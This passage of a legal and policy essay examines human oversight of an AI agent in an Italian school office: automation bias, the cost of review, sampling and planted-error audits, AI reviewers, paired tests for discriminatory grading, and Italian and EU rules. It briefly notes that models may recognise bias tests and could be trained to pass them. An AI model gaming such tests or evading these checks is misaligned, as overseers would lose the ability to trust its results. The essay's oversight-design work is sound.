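Choosing strangers for their skill at arithmetic is an artificial task, but the sample is large and consists of people who make similar decisions at work. The study is good evidence that professionals who can overrule a system will not necessarily do so when it is wrong.

Other findings favour human review. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies that observed no automation bias, and all four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the studies that did observe it used online workers with no stake in the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the general public, though the two groups differ in more than training.

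Judges do not always follow algorithmic advice. In a randomised trial described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, judges followed a risk tool's recommendation 70% of the time. Another study in the review found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

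Officials who know the transfer rules should therefore do better than online workers. But the radiologists were also working in their own specialty, so expertise alone is not enough to catch an automated system's errors.

### The arithmetic of reviewing every case

If a ministry's agent handles 10,000 cases and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 100 errors. At five minutes a case, a full review would take about 833 hours, or 23 weeks of one official's time at 36 hours a week. Five minutes may be too little, since participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. At 10.8 minutes a case, the review would take 1,800 hours.

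The official will also sometimes change a result that was right, and she has 9,900 opportunities to do so.

| Errors she catches | Correct results she wrongly changes | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 100 |
| 40% | 0.1% | 70 |
| 40% | 1% | 159 |
| 80% | 1% | 119 |

A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors does more harm than good if she wrongly changes more than about 0.4% of the correct results. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overruled their models far more often than that, though not always wrongly.

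Review is more useful when the agent is less reliable. If the agent gets 10% of 10,000 cases wrong, an official who catches 40% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct results reduces the number of errors from 1,000 to 690. An office should therefore spend its officials' time on hardship grades and leave the sorting of posts to a tested program. The law also calls for someone who can answer for the decision, so accuracy is not the only reason to involve people, but an office that ignores these error rates could pay for a review that leaves teachers worse off.

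### What a sample can show

An office can learn a good deal about its system by reviewing far fewer cases. A random sample of 300 takes 25 hours to review at five minutes per case. If 1% of all cases are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The official may still miss the error. If she recognises only 40% of the errors she sees, her chance of finding at least one falls to about 70%, and she would need to check about 750 cases to bring it back to 95%. Even if she recognises every error and finds none in 300 cases, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 100 people. If she finds three, the rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%.

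Sampling works best for faults that recur. If several sampled teachers had only ten days to send a certificate, the official can search the log for everyone else with a short deadline and reopen their cases. This is worth doing before the notices go out, because one successful appeal against a faulty learning system will probably undermine the whole mass procedure (Marchetti 2021, *La garanzia dello human in the loop*).

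Reviewers who check only a sample of cases can easily miss rare errors. If the agent misreads foreign medical certificates and only 20 of the 10,000 teachers have one, a sample of 300 has about a 46% chance of including at least one of them. The office could draw a separate sample from such groups, but only if it suspects a problem there.

Checking a random sample of 300 out of 10,000 decisions does little for an individual teacher. She has a 3% chance of being in the sample, and if 100 of the decisions are wrong, on average 97 of those lie outside it. A good sample helps the authority prove that it checks its software, but it adds no human contribution to the other 9,700 decisions, and the Council of State requires one in every case.

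### Designs that might make review effective

An office could ask for approval only when an action is irreversible or harms someone. Magentic-UI, the system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, asks its user before it takes an irreversible step. This saves attention for the actions that matter, but the agent's email to Dario would probably have passed as routine, since it changed no record and only asked for a document. Harmful decisions are also hard to single out when people compete for posts, because a favourable grade for Carla harms Dario. The office would do better to list the steps with legal consequences, such as setting a deadline, closing a request or grading hardship, and have ordinary software hold them until an official approves.

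The system can also send its doubtful cases to a person, though systems vary in how well they do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, the difference is 960 reviews, or 80 hours at five minutes each. The office should compare systems on this before buying one. It should also sample the cases the system did not send, because an agent can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

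Reviewers need time and real authority. Marchetti quotes guidance from Europe's data protection authorities that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. She doubts that ordinary officials have the technical skill to check even a rule-based program like the one that placed the teachers. She suggests that the supplier should help during both the system's design and its use, and that public bodies should build their own expertise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overruling a system should not harm an official's career, as it easily can if managers judge officials by how many files they close.

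Small differences in effort also affect whether reviewers correct errors. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers who had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. A school office creates the same incentive if an official can confirm a grade with one click but has to write a page to change it. The office could ask for two sentences of reasons for either decision. But it should not make changes effortless, because the extra work also led the workers in the experiment to alter fewer correct figures.

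Recording how often officials overrule the agent takes little effort and shows whether they use their power at all. The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows that the rate alone cannot establish whether they use it well, so the office should also record the reason for each change and whether the change stood after any later objection. If the office assigns files at random and one official changes 20% of the grades while another changes none, it has reason to review both officials' decisions. It should not set a target rate, because officials would then change grades to meet it.

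The most informative way to check the officials' review is to plant files with known errors. The office could mix 20 invented hardship claims into the real ones and remove them before anyone assigns posts. If the officials catch eight, their review finds roughly 40% of such errors, although with only 20 files the true rate could be from 19% to 64%. Some of the files should resemble Dario's, with a justification that reads well and a deadline that no hospital could meet.

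Known errors can also be used to train reviewers. In the coding study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

Vigilance seems to fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because the second group had only six people, but it is a reason to plant errors throughout the year instead of only at a training day.

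### AI systems as reviewers

Human review remains expensive even when an office designs it well. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could make oversight cheaper. In Caputo's view, expertise has made government harder to oversee, and the procedures meant to correct this have made it slower and even harder to follow. US agencies could use AI to process claims while courts, Congress and the public use it to question the resulting records.

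Caputo proposes three legal rules for this arrangement:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- An update that in effect amends the rule the system applies would require a new legal procedure.
- Courts would give weight to an agency's use of AI if it had audited the system against set standards, which Caputo calls "deference to audit".

One audit can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

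The case for AI reviewers is strongest when the work involves comparisons that exhaust people. A second system in the school office could check every extracted score against the staff register, list every unusually short deadline, and pick out pairs like Carla and Dario, who have similar facts but different grades. It might also help when facts are missing. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) proposes a framework to stop AI adjudicators from presuming facts that a file does not contain.

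A second check is worth much less if it misses the same errors as the first. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same ones. For this reason, *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, does not count agreement between versions from one model family as independent evidence. In the earlier experiments with teams of Claude agents, peer review did not reliably close the safety gap. The office should therefore use a model from another supplier for the second check, or conventional software where scores and dates are enough, and test it with the same planted errors it uses to test its officials.

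An AI reviewer could not itself meet the Council of State's requirement, in judgment 8472, for a human contribution. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Caputo discusses letting AI propose the thresholds for safety evaluations but says that an accountable human might still have to accept or reject them. Marchetti similarly points out that testing an algorithm before use improves its accuracy but leaves the decision entirely automated. Deferring to an audit would also fit poorly with Italian law, because judgment 2270 lets the court examine every part of the process. An Italian office could still submit an audit as evidence that it had checked its tool.

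An official can legitimately use the second system to decide which files to examine, and she makes the human contribution when she examines the ones it flags. But if the system does not flag Dario's request and nobody opens it, two machines have handled his case without that contribution.

With 90 hardship claims, the office can avoid this by having an official grade them all before the second system checks her grades. Grading 10,000 claims at 20 minutes each would take 3,333 hours, so the office would have to hire more officials or replace most of the open-ended grading with a published table of points.

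## Non-discrimination and tests of outcomes

An official who reads every hardship claim can still miss a pattern across them. If the agent treats teachers with foreign surnames slightly worse, each grade may look reasonable by itself. In paragraph 15.3 of judgment 8472, the Council of State added a principle for this kind of fault. An algorithm must not discriminate, even if people can know and understand it and it is not the only reason for the decision.

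### Recital 71 and the correction of data

The court took the principle from recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Recitals are paragraphs of the preamble that explain the articles but are not binding by themselves. Under recital 71, organisations that profile people should use suitable mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the causes of inaccurate data and keep the risk of errors low. They should also prevent discriminatory effects based on racial or ethnic origin, political opinion, religion or belief, trade union membership, genetic status, health or sexual orientation.

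The recital's list omits sex and age. This matters little in Italy, because Article 3 of the Constitution forbids distinctions of sex, race, language, religion, political opinion, and personal and social conditions. The non-discrimination principle would therefore apply even without the recital, and a school office could not defend a bias against women by pointing to the omission.

The court's remedy was to correct the input data, which it said requires the cooperation of whoever instructs the machine. This works for a placement program, whose inputs are scores and preferences. A language model can also pick up a bias from its developer's training text, which the school office cannot correct.

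Carloni reads a separate data quality requirement into the same recital, and asks whether correct data are good enough if they are largely incomplete. Dario's file had this problem because it lacked the specialist's certificate, even if everything in it was accurate.

### What the court did not find

The Council of State stated the principle of non-discrimination but did not apply it. It faulted the placement program for being opaque and did not identify any group that the program had disadvantaged because of a protected trait.

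The unequal treatment the court found in paragraph 17 came from the five-year rule for support teachers. Parliament had waived a similar rule, which tied teachers to their location for three years, so that those hired earlier could take part in the 2016 round. The court called the difference in treatment unreasonable.

People wrote that rule, and officials applying it by hand would have excluded the same teachers. Better software or cleaner data would not have helped, because the fault was in the ministry's instructions to the program. Teaching pupils with disabilities is also not one of the traits listed in recital 71. Paragraph 17 is good authority on unequal rules, but it doesn't cover how to detect a bias that nobody wrote down.

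### A paired test

Carloni suggests that courts can judge discrimination mainly by an algorithm's effects and results. Judges would first have to work out which outward signs point to discrimination, as they have done with officials' misuse of discretion.

The non-discrimination principle is easier to apply to agents than knowability, because anyone who can submit requests to an agent can compare its answers without reading its weights. Agents also need such tests more than the placement program did, because the school-office agent reads letters, which the program did not, and sees names, birthplaces, family details and each teacher's way of writing.

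Researchers have long tested human employers for discrimination by sending out applications that match in everything relevant to the job but signal, for instance, different ethnic origins. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls these correspondence audits the gold standard for showing that a trait caused a difference in outcomes.

Suppose that the school office wants to know whether a Romanian name lowers a hardship grade. It could proceed as follows:

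1. It writes 1,000 realistic transfer requests and makes two copies of each, one with an Italian name and one with a Romanian name. Nothing else differs.
2. It submits all 2,000 copies separately and in random order to the same version of the agent, with the email and database tools connected to a simulation.
3. It records whether each copy gets the grade "serious".
4. It sets aside the pairs in which both copies got the same result and counts the rest.

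The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| | Romanian name: serious | Romanian name: not serious |
|---|---|---|
| Italian name: serious | 300 | 40 |
| Italian name: not serious | 20 | 640 |

In 940 pairs the name made no difference. The evidence lies in the other 60, of which 40 favoured the Italian name and 20 the Romanian one. If the agent had no preference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

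(40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

A value above about 2 or below about -2 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Sixty coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 only a little more than 1% of the time, so the office should conclude that the name probably matters. Many studies report the square of the value, often with a small correction.

The agent showed a modest bias, grading 34% of the requests with Italian names as serious and 32% of those with Romanian names. The test proves little about any one teacher's case, because most Romanian applicants would have received the same grade under an Italian name. But the result could matter in court. Under EU equality law, once claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove there was none.

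A test that finds no significant bias is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. With 60 split pairs, any result closer than 38 to 22 falls short of the usual threshold for significance, so an agent with a real bias of about one percentage point could pass. Testing many traits can also produce false alarms. An office that tests 20 traits at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent, so it needs a stricter threshold for each.

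### Separating bias from noise

An agent may grade the same request differently on two occasions, even if the name on it stays the same. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* by having models score 572 CVs for 11 jobs seven times. Of the five candidates with the best average scores for each job, about 30% dropped out of the top five in a given run with GPT-6 Luna and 18% with GPT-6.1 Sol, even though the inputs were identical each time.

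When the researchers added a name or a line about gender, ethnicity or origin, these two models' shortlists changed about as much as in an ordinary rerun, or less. The additions had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores or ranks. Ul Haq and colleagues rightly decline to call the models unbiased, because this much random variation could hide a small bias.

If random variation splits another 200 pairs in the invented example, 100 in each direction, the counts become 140 and 120. The difference is still 20, but the statistic falls from 2.6 to 1.2 and the office would see nothing unusual. An agent could therefore pass the test because it is inconsistent. The office should also run identical copies of requests to learn how many pairs split by chance, and grade each request several times if the number is high.

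A model can also give consistent results and still be sensitive to small changes in its input. Laya, a small model in the same study, gave identical results in every run. When the researchers added a single line to a CV, between 12% and 24% of its shortlisted candidates fell out of the top five, including those from the reference groups. An office that compared a request with a Romanian name to one with no name might mistake this sensitivity for ethnic bias. It has to compare two copies of the request that each have a different name added.

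### Biases that tests have found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a large paired test of 14 models. The researchers asked each model whether to invite fictitious applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs per model that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, invited only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The models released from 2024 onwards either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points.

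GPT-5.4-mini had more split pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo (1,775 against 1,396), but they were divided almost evenly between the two groups (871 to 904). A name can thus change many individual results without giving either group an overall advantage. The non-discrimination principle has little bearing on that, but an applicant who lost because of her name would have good reason to call the decision arbitrary.

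The agent's written reasons would probably not reveal such a bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that changed seven models' decisions on job interviews, loans and university places but that the models rarely gave as reasons. In hiring, changing names, pronouns or similar signals moved acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points in favour of women and of applicants with Black-sounding names. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. In the rest, it described the same debts as too risky in some responses and acceptable in others.

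Most of these recent results show bias in favour of groups that employers have traditionally disadvantaged. That does not make the bias lawful in a ranking of teachers, where raising one candidate's grade because of her name takes a post from another. The results also come mainly from tests with American names and English texts, so an Italian office cannot assume that its agent's bias would have the same direction or size.

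The form of a test can also change its result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how 14 models handled requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models slightly favoured ethnic minorities when rating claimants one at a time, but put Asian claimants slightly behind white ones when ranking several together.

In a third task, the models divided 10,000 dollars among the claimants. When the requests differed only in the names, nearly all the models split the money equally, and the average gap between racial groups was only 36 dollars. The gap rose to 121 dollars when the claimants' stories also differed, which made the comparison less obvious. The models may have recognised the first version as a test, or they may have learned in training to handle such obvious comparisons evenly. Either way, the school office should never show its agent both requests in a pair together,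 and should place each one among ordinary requests.

In Lukk's study, the explanation for the hardship mattered much more than the claimant's name. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause received 469 dollars more than those who had caused it themselves, and people with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism received even less. If the school-office agent did the same, a teacher caring for a father with alcohol-related liver disease might get a lower grade than one caring for a father with cancer. Blame is not among the criteria, and the difference might count as discrimination based on health, which a test limited to names would not detect.

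### Proxies and free text

Removing names from the files would not solve the problem, because other details can act as proxies for a trait. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan task, Gemma 3 27B approved applicants 4.8 percentage points more often when the application suggested good English, and 4.4 points more often when its tone was formal. Neither is a protected trait in recital 71, but both can reflect where someone grew up. Writing in formal Italian is also not evidence that a teacher's father is ill.

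Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested writing more directly in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They placed real conversations between people and chatbots before a standard question, such as whether the user qualified for an American government benefit. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified, although the question contained all the relevant facts and gender was not one of them. Some users may have stated their identity in the conversation, so style is not the only possible explanation. The practical result is the same for the office, because teachers' letters contain both kinds of clue.

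Free text also makes it harder to build a pair that differs only in the trait being tested. A letter about pregnancy or military service may no longer make sense after "he" is changed to "she". Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check their altered texts and discarded 42% of the factors they had planned to test, often because the alteration changed something else. A school office would need people who know teachers' files to read at least a sample of its pairs.

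### Bias before the final grade

A multi-step agent can treat people differently before it grades them, for example when it summarises their records. Rickman (2025), *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 care records from a London local authority, made a male and a female version of each and had models summarise them. Summaries by Google's Gemma tended to play down women's needs. One man's summary mentioned delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching woman's referred only to "subsequent health complications". Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences by gender.

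Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's care. But if the school-office agent summarised letters in this way, an official who graded from the summaries could apply the criteria perfectly and still disadvantage women. The office should compare both the extracted facts and the grades within each pair.

Requests for documents should be tested the same way. Suppose the agent asks only the Romanian copy for another certificate in 90 pairs, and only the Italian copy in 50. The McNemar statistic is 3.4, which is stronger evidence than the grades gave. Yet the final grades might be identical if the simulated teachers always reply at once, whereas some real teachers would wait three weeks for a hospital to respond, as Dario did. The simulation therefore needs to include slow hospitals and missed emails, and the office should count every extra request and short deadline as an outcome.

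More fundamentally, a paired test cannot detect a uniform rule that hurts one group more, because it changes only the trait. If everyone has ten days to send a certificate, both copies in a pair get ten days, but teachers whose parents live abroad will miss the deadline more often. Recital 71 also covers measures that have discriminatory effects, so the office has to compare real results between groups too. That comparison is harder to interpret because the groups may differ in relevant ways. The office may also hold no data on ethnicity or religion, which a paired test doesn't need because its applicants are invented.

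### Repeating the test after an update

A test result applies only to the version the office tested. Among the OpenAI models Gao and colleagues examined, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.1 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. These results show that a supplier's next model may lean the other way, although one model from 2023 cannot establish how its whole generation behaved. A new instruction or tool could also change the agent's behaviour.

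*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* warns that correspondence audits are too expensive to repeat every time a developer retrains a model. Most of that expense comes from writing the matched files, which the office can largely reuse. Running them is cheap by comparison, since Ul Haq and colleagues paid between $0.79 and $9.65 per 1,000 calls to the two GPT models for the CV test. At those prices, 2,000 requests with 12 calls each would cost roughly $19 to $232, though long medical files would cost more.

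The office can therefore test each new version before it handles real requests, if its contract lets it delay the update. It should keep the test pairs secret from the supplier and replace some of them each time, because a developer who had them could train the model to pass.

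## How statutes and guidelines took up the court's principles

The 2019 judgments forbid discrimination but do not require a school office to test its agent before every update or to secure a contractual right to run those tests. Later rules contain more practical detail. Italy has put several of the court's principles into statutes, its digital agency AgID has written guidelines for public bodies, and the EU has adopted the AI Act. Italy's procurement code follows the court most closely, but it governs only public contracts.

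### Article 30 of the procurement code

The government asked the Council of State to draft the new code on public contracts, legislative decree 36/2023, which helps explain why Article 30 closely resembles its judgment 8472. The article covers automated procedures throughout the life of a contract. A typical example would be a program that scores bids for a school canteen contract.

Paragraph 1 directs contracting authorities to automate their activities where possible, with AI as one possible means. Nexa's *Intelligenza artificiale e tecnologie di registri distribuiti nel nuovo Codice degli appalti*, a mailing-list post from before the code took effect, includes a draft in which the paragraph ended there. The final version also requires authorities to follow the specific rules on these technologies, which now include the AI Act.

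Under paragraph 2(a), an authority that buys or develops such a tool must ensure that its source code, documentation and any other material that helps explain how it works are available. Gilda had to go to court to get the transfer program's code, and its engineers then found that documentation was missing. That last category, "any other material", matters most for an AI agent because it can cover the agent's instructions, tool permissions and test results.

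The paragraph does not specify who may see this material. Article 35 of the code denies access to an authority's digital platforms and infrastructure where intellectual property rights cover them, unless a bidder needs that access to defend its interests in court. Judgment 8472 had rejected trade secrecy outright as an objection, so the code protects suppliers more than the court did.

Paragraph 2(b) adds a requirement that tender documents include maintenance clauses, so that someone has to correct errors and unwanted effects of the automation. Judgment 2270 required authorities to keep testing and updating their algorithms but did not set out how to make suppliers help.

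Paragraph 3 applies to automated decisions and takes over the court's principles by name:

- **Knowability and comprehensibility.** Every economic operator, usually a company bidding for a contract, may know that an automated process concerns it and receive "meaningful information" on the logic. The data protection regulation gives this right only to individuals. But the paragraph drops the longer list in judgment 2270.
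- **Non-exclusivity.** The process must include a human contribution able to check, validate or refute the automated decision. These are the words of judgment 8472, without its comparison to a human in the loop. A court will probably read them in the same way.
- **Non-discrimination.** The authority must take suitable technical and organisational measures to prevent discriminatory effects on economic operators.

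Paragraph 4 turns much of recital 71 into binding rules. Authorities must correct the causes of inaccurate data, minimise errors and prevent discrimination against individuals based on a list of traits, which includes gender, a trait the recital omits. Paragraph 5 requires public bodies to publish on their websites a list of the tools they use, which the court had not asked for. The list lets people find out about a tool before it affects them, but it need not explain how each tool works.

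Article 30 contains no separate principle of imputability. Article 15 partly makes up for this by requiring an official in charge of each project, and Article 19, as reproduced in ANAC's *Newsletter n. 7/2023* (2023), requires authorities to make their activities traceable. Article 30 also sets no penalty, so a company that loses a contract because of faulty software has to challenge the award.

None of this helps Dario, because assigning teachers to posts is not procurement. The school office does procure the agent itself, but the agent does not automate that purchase, so Article 30 probably does not require the office to obtain the source code.

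### Law 132/2025

Two years later, Parliament adopted a rule for the whole public administration in Article 14 of Law 132/2025. The law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, promotes the "anthropocentric" use of AI. The legal scholar Francesco Manganaro writes that it followed a long parliamentary debate and some interesting administrative case law. But Article 14 borrows less from that case law than the procurement code does.

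Its first paragraph lets public bodies use AI to become more efficient, shorten procedures and improve services. They must ensure that the people concerned can know how the AI works and that its use is traceable. Paragraph 2 confines AI to an instrumental, supporting role in administrative decisions. Its use must respect the decision-making power of the person, who remains "solely responsible" for the decisions and for the procedures in which the authority used AI.

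Limiting AI to a supporting role is stricter than anything the judgments required. Judgment 2270 encouraged computer procedures that lead directly to the final decision, and judgment 8472 required a human contribution able to check or overturn it. Under paragraph 2, an authority can't let AI issue the final decision even when the law fixes the result. The basic version of the school-office agent would breach this rule because it assigns posts and sends notices before an official has made a decision.

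However, the law uses the EU AI Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only applies rules written by people. The placement program would therefore fall outside Article 14, and the 2019 judgments would still govern it. This gives a ministry that wants full automation a reason to choose rule-based software, which is older and also easier to explain.

The statute adds traceability to what the judgments required. Authorities already had to prove that an automated process was lawful, and the statute also calls for a record of its use. The paragraph applies to "procedures" too, so it can cover the email in which the agent gave Dario ten days. But it does not specify what the record must contain or how long the authority must keep it. A careless reader of the statute might accept a note that the office "used AI in transfer requests", although Dario would learn nothing from it.

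Article 14's wording on human control is weaker than it looks. Article 15 of the same law, on the courts, reserves to the judge every decision on how to interpret the law and evaluate facts and evidence, but Article 14 reserves no such decisions to officials. The office could argue that its agent may evaluate the medical papers as long as an official signs the list. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores is a good answer to that argument, but the statute itself does not settle the matter.

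Making one person solely responsible can also work against the court's idea of imputability. An official with 600 requests and no access to the supplier's records cannot check the software, even if a statute makes her responsible. The paragraph should not free the public body from paying damages, since Article 28 of the Constitution still applies.

Article 14 does not mention discrimination, source code, a public list of tools or a right to human review. Article 3 fills some of the gaps with general principles, including explainability, non-discrimination and human oversight. A public body that ignores Article 14 faces no penalty, and the person affected has no special remedy, so Dario would have to use the ordinary ones.

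The law may also be open to a narrow reading. Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale* points out that the law adds no duties to those in the EU regulation, under Article 3(5). A public body could therefore argue that knowability and traceability are only aims, which would leave Article 14 with almost no effect. It makes more sense to read Article 3(5) as sparing AI systems extra technical requirements, and Article 14 as a rule on how authorities use their own powers.

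The Democratic Party, then in opposition, proposed an amendment that would have put administrative procedures and decisions at the centre of the rules, but the majority rejected it, according to Deputati PD. The party also complained that nobody could modernise the administration without investment. This is a partisan account, but the statute supports the complaint about money, because paragraph 4 requires public bodies to comply using the staff and funds they already have. Officials need time to read hardship claims properly, and that time has to be funded.

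Article 24 delegates further rules to the government. The *Relazione illustrativa*, the government's explanatory report to a draft decree, covers the powers of the national AI authorities and the use of AI in public administration. Such a decree could add the missing sanctions.

### AgID's guidelines

AgID issued its final guidelines on adopting AI with Determination 169 of 9 November 2026 (Luciana Maci, *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA, ecco le linee guida AgID*, 2026). The official gazette carried a notice of them on 16 November, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale nella Pubblica Amministrazione adottate le nuove Linee guida AgID* (2026). The guidelines also concern schools, according to the headline of La Tecnica della Scuola's *Intelligenza artificiale nelle PA. Pubblicate le Linee guida AgID*.

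The guidelines on developing and on buying AI still appear to be drafts. AgID adopted both drafts with Determination 43/2026, and its press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) invited comments from 12 March to 11 April. According to the act that opened the consultation, AgID must also consult the administrations concerned and the data protection authority, and obtain an opinion from the joint conference of the state, regions and municipalities, before it can adopt a final text. Final adoption matters because the Council of State advised in 2017 that guidelines from this procedure bind public bodies and that courts can enforce them.

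The final guidelines repeat the main idea of Article 14. According to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA le Linee guida AgID* (2026), AI may support an office but does not replace the administration's responsibility for its decisions. Placing responsibility on the administration is closer to judgment 8472 than to the statute, which makes a person "solely responsible".

The guidelines add organisational duties that neither the court nor Parliament spelled out. The journalist Federica Meta (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale nella PA*, lists an AI strategy within each body's general plan of activities, defined responsibilities, measured results and staff training. The guidelines are also meant to keep public bodies independent of their suppliers. That independence could be more useful to a school office than another statement of principle, because an office that cannot change supplier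 is poorly placed to demand logs or delay an update.

The guidelines' treatment of agents is less clear. In slides about the earlier adoption draft, AgID (2025) listed inference, bias and general-purpose models as topics in the chapter on AI, with no separate heading for agents. The use cases included support for tender procedures and for decisions on urban mobility. An agent can do both, but "support" does not specify how many steps it may take before an official checks its work.

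AgID's draft procurement guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida per il procurement di IA nella Pubblica Amministrazione* (2026), are broad enough to cover agents. They apply to every part of an application or infrastructure that uses AI, whether AI is a built-in component or supports the main functions. A supplier could not avoid them by describing the school-office agent as ordinary workflow software with a language model inside.

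AgID's development draft (2026) has a separate section on the principles of Law 132/2025. The first principle combines fundamental rights, transparency, proportionality and non-discrimination. Proportionality is a useful test for an agent because it gives the office a reason to ask whether a sorting program and a web form would be enough.

Specific rules on logs and autonomy would fit best in AgID's supporting documents, which the agency plans to update as technology changes. One of them, the *Schema di Capitolato tecnico*, is a model technical specification that public bodies can adapt for their tenders. A clause in it on full logs, fixed model versions and the steps that need approval would be available to small offices that have no lawyer to write one. If a contract promised human control only in general terms, the supplier would not know to hold back the email to Dario.

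### Which AI Act duties would reach the school office

The AI Act has no category for agents. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that normally count as high-risk. They include deciding, for a public authority, whether people qualify for essential benefits, and making decisions that affect the terms of an employment relationship. A teacher's place of work is one of those terms, so the school-office agent probably falls under the second use. Much administrative work, such as granting building permits, is not on the list.

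A system on the list is exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, evaluates personal aspects such as their health or economic situation. Grading Dario's hardship is profiling. The provider of a separate agent that only collected documents could claim the exemption, even though Dario lost the post because of the request for a certificate. According to Steptoe, providers that use the exemption must still register the system in the EU database, though they now have to supply less information.

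For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. The measures must match the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy, which makes the article better suited to agents than the Italian statutes. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
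- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 is more precise than the court's "human contribution", but it does not require anyone to act before each result takes effect. An official who monitors the agent and can stop it might satisfy Article 14 even if the agent assigns posts by itself, which judgment 8472 would not allow. Article 14 also helpfully mentions automation bias, though the experiments with trained doctors suggest that awareness alone does not protect much against it.

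Article 26 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The school office would have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the agent, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It would also have to tell teachers that it was using the agent to help decide their requests and, as an employer, inform them and their representatives before it started using the agent. Gilda would then learn about the software before the transfers rather than after. Article 27 also requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

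The office must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. That is short compared with how long disputes can last. The Bari labour court decided a dispute over a 2016 transfer in May 2023, more than six years after logs kept only for the minimum period would have been deleted. An office whose supplier stores everything could also argue that it doesn't control the logs, an excuse that the Council of State rejected for subsidy records in judgment 4929/2025.

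An office that builds its own agent on a general-purpose model may also become a provider, with the heavier duties of a manufacturer. The original system's provider normally has to help in such a case, but Steptoe notes an exception where that provider has expressly prohibited turning the system into a high-risk one. The office should check the licence for such a prohibition before using the agent to grade teachers.

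Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Dario could ask the office what part the agent played, but he would not get the source code and might not get the instructions. The right is therefore narrower than the principle of knowability in judgment 2270.

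Fines are possible under the Act, but each member state decides how far they apply to its own public bodies.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The EU has postponed most of these duties. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply, and moved them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The current dates that matter most for public bodies are these:

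| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Systems that deal directly with people must make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

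If the school office starts using its agent before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes the design, the high-risk duties need not apply until August 2030. Replacing the language model might well count as a significant change, but the office and its supplier would have a reason to call it a routine update.

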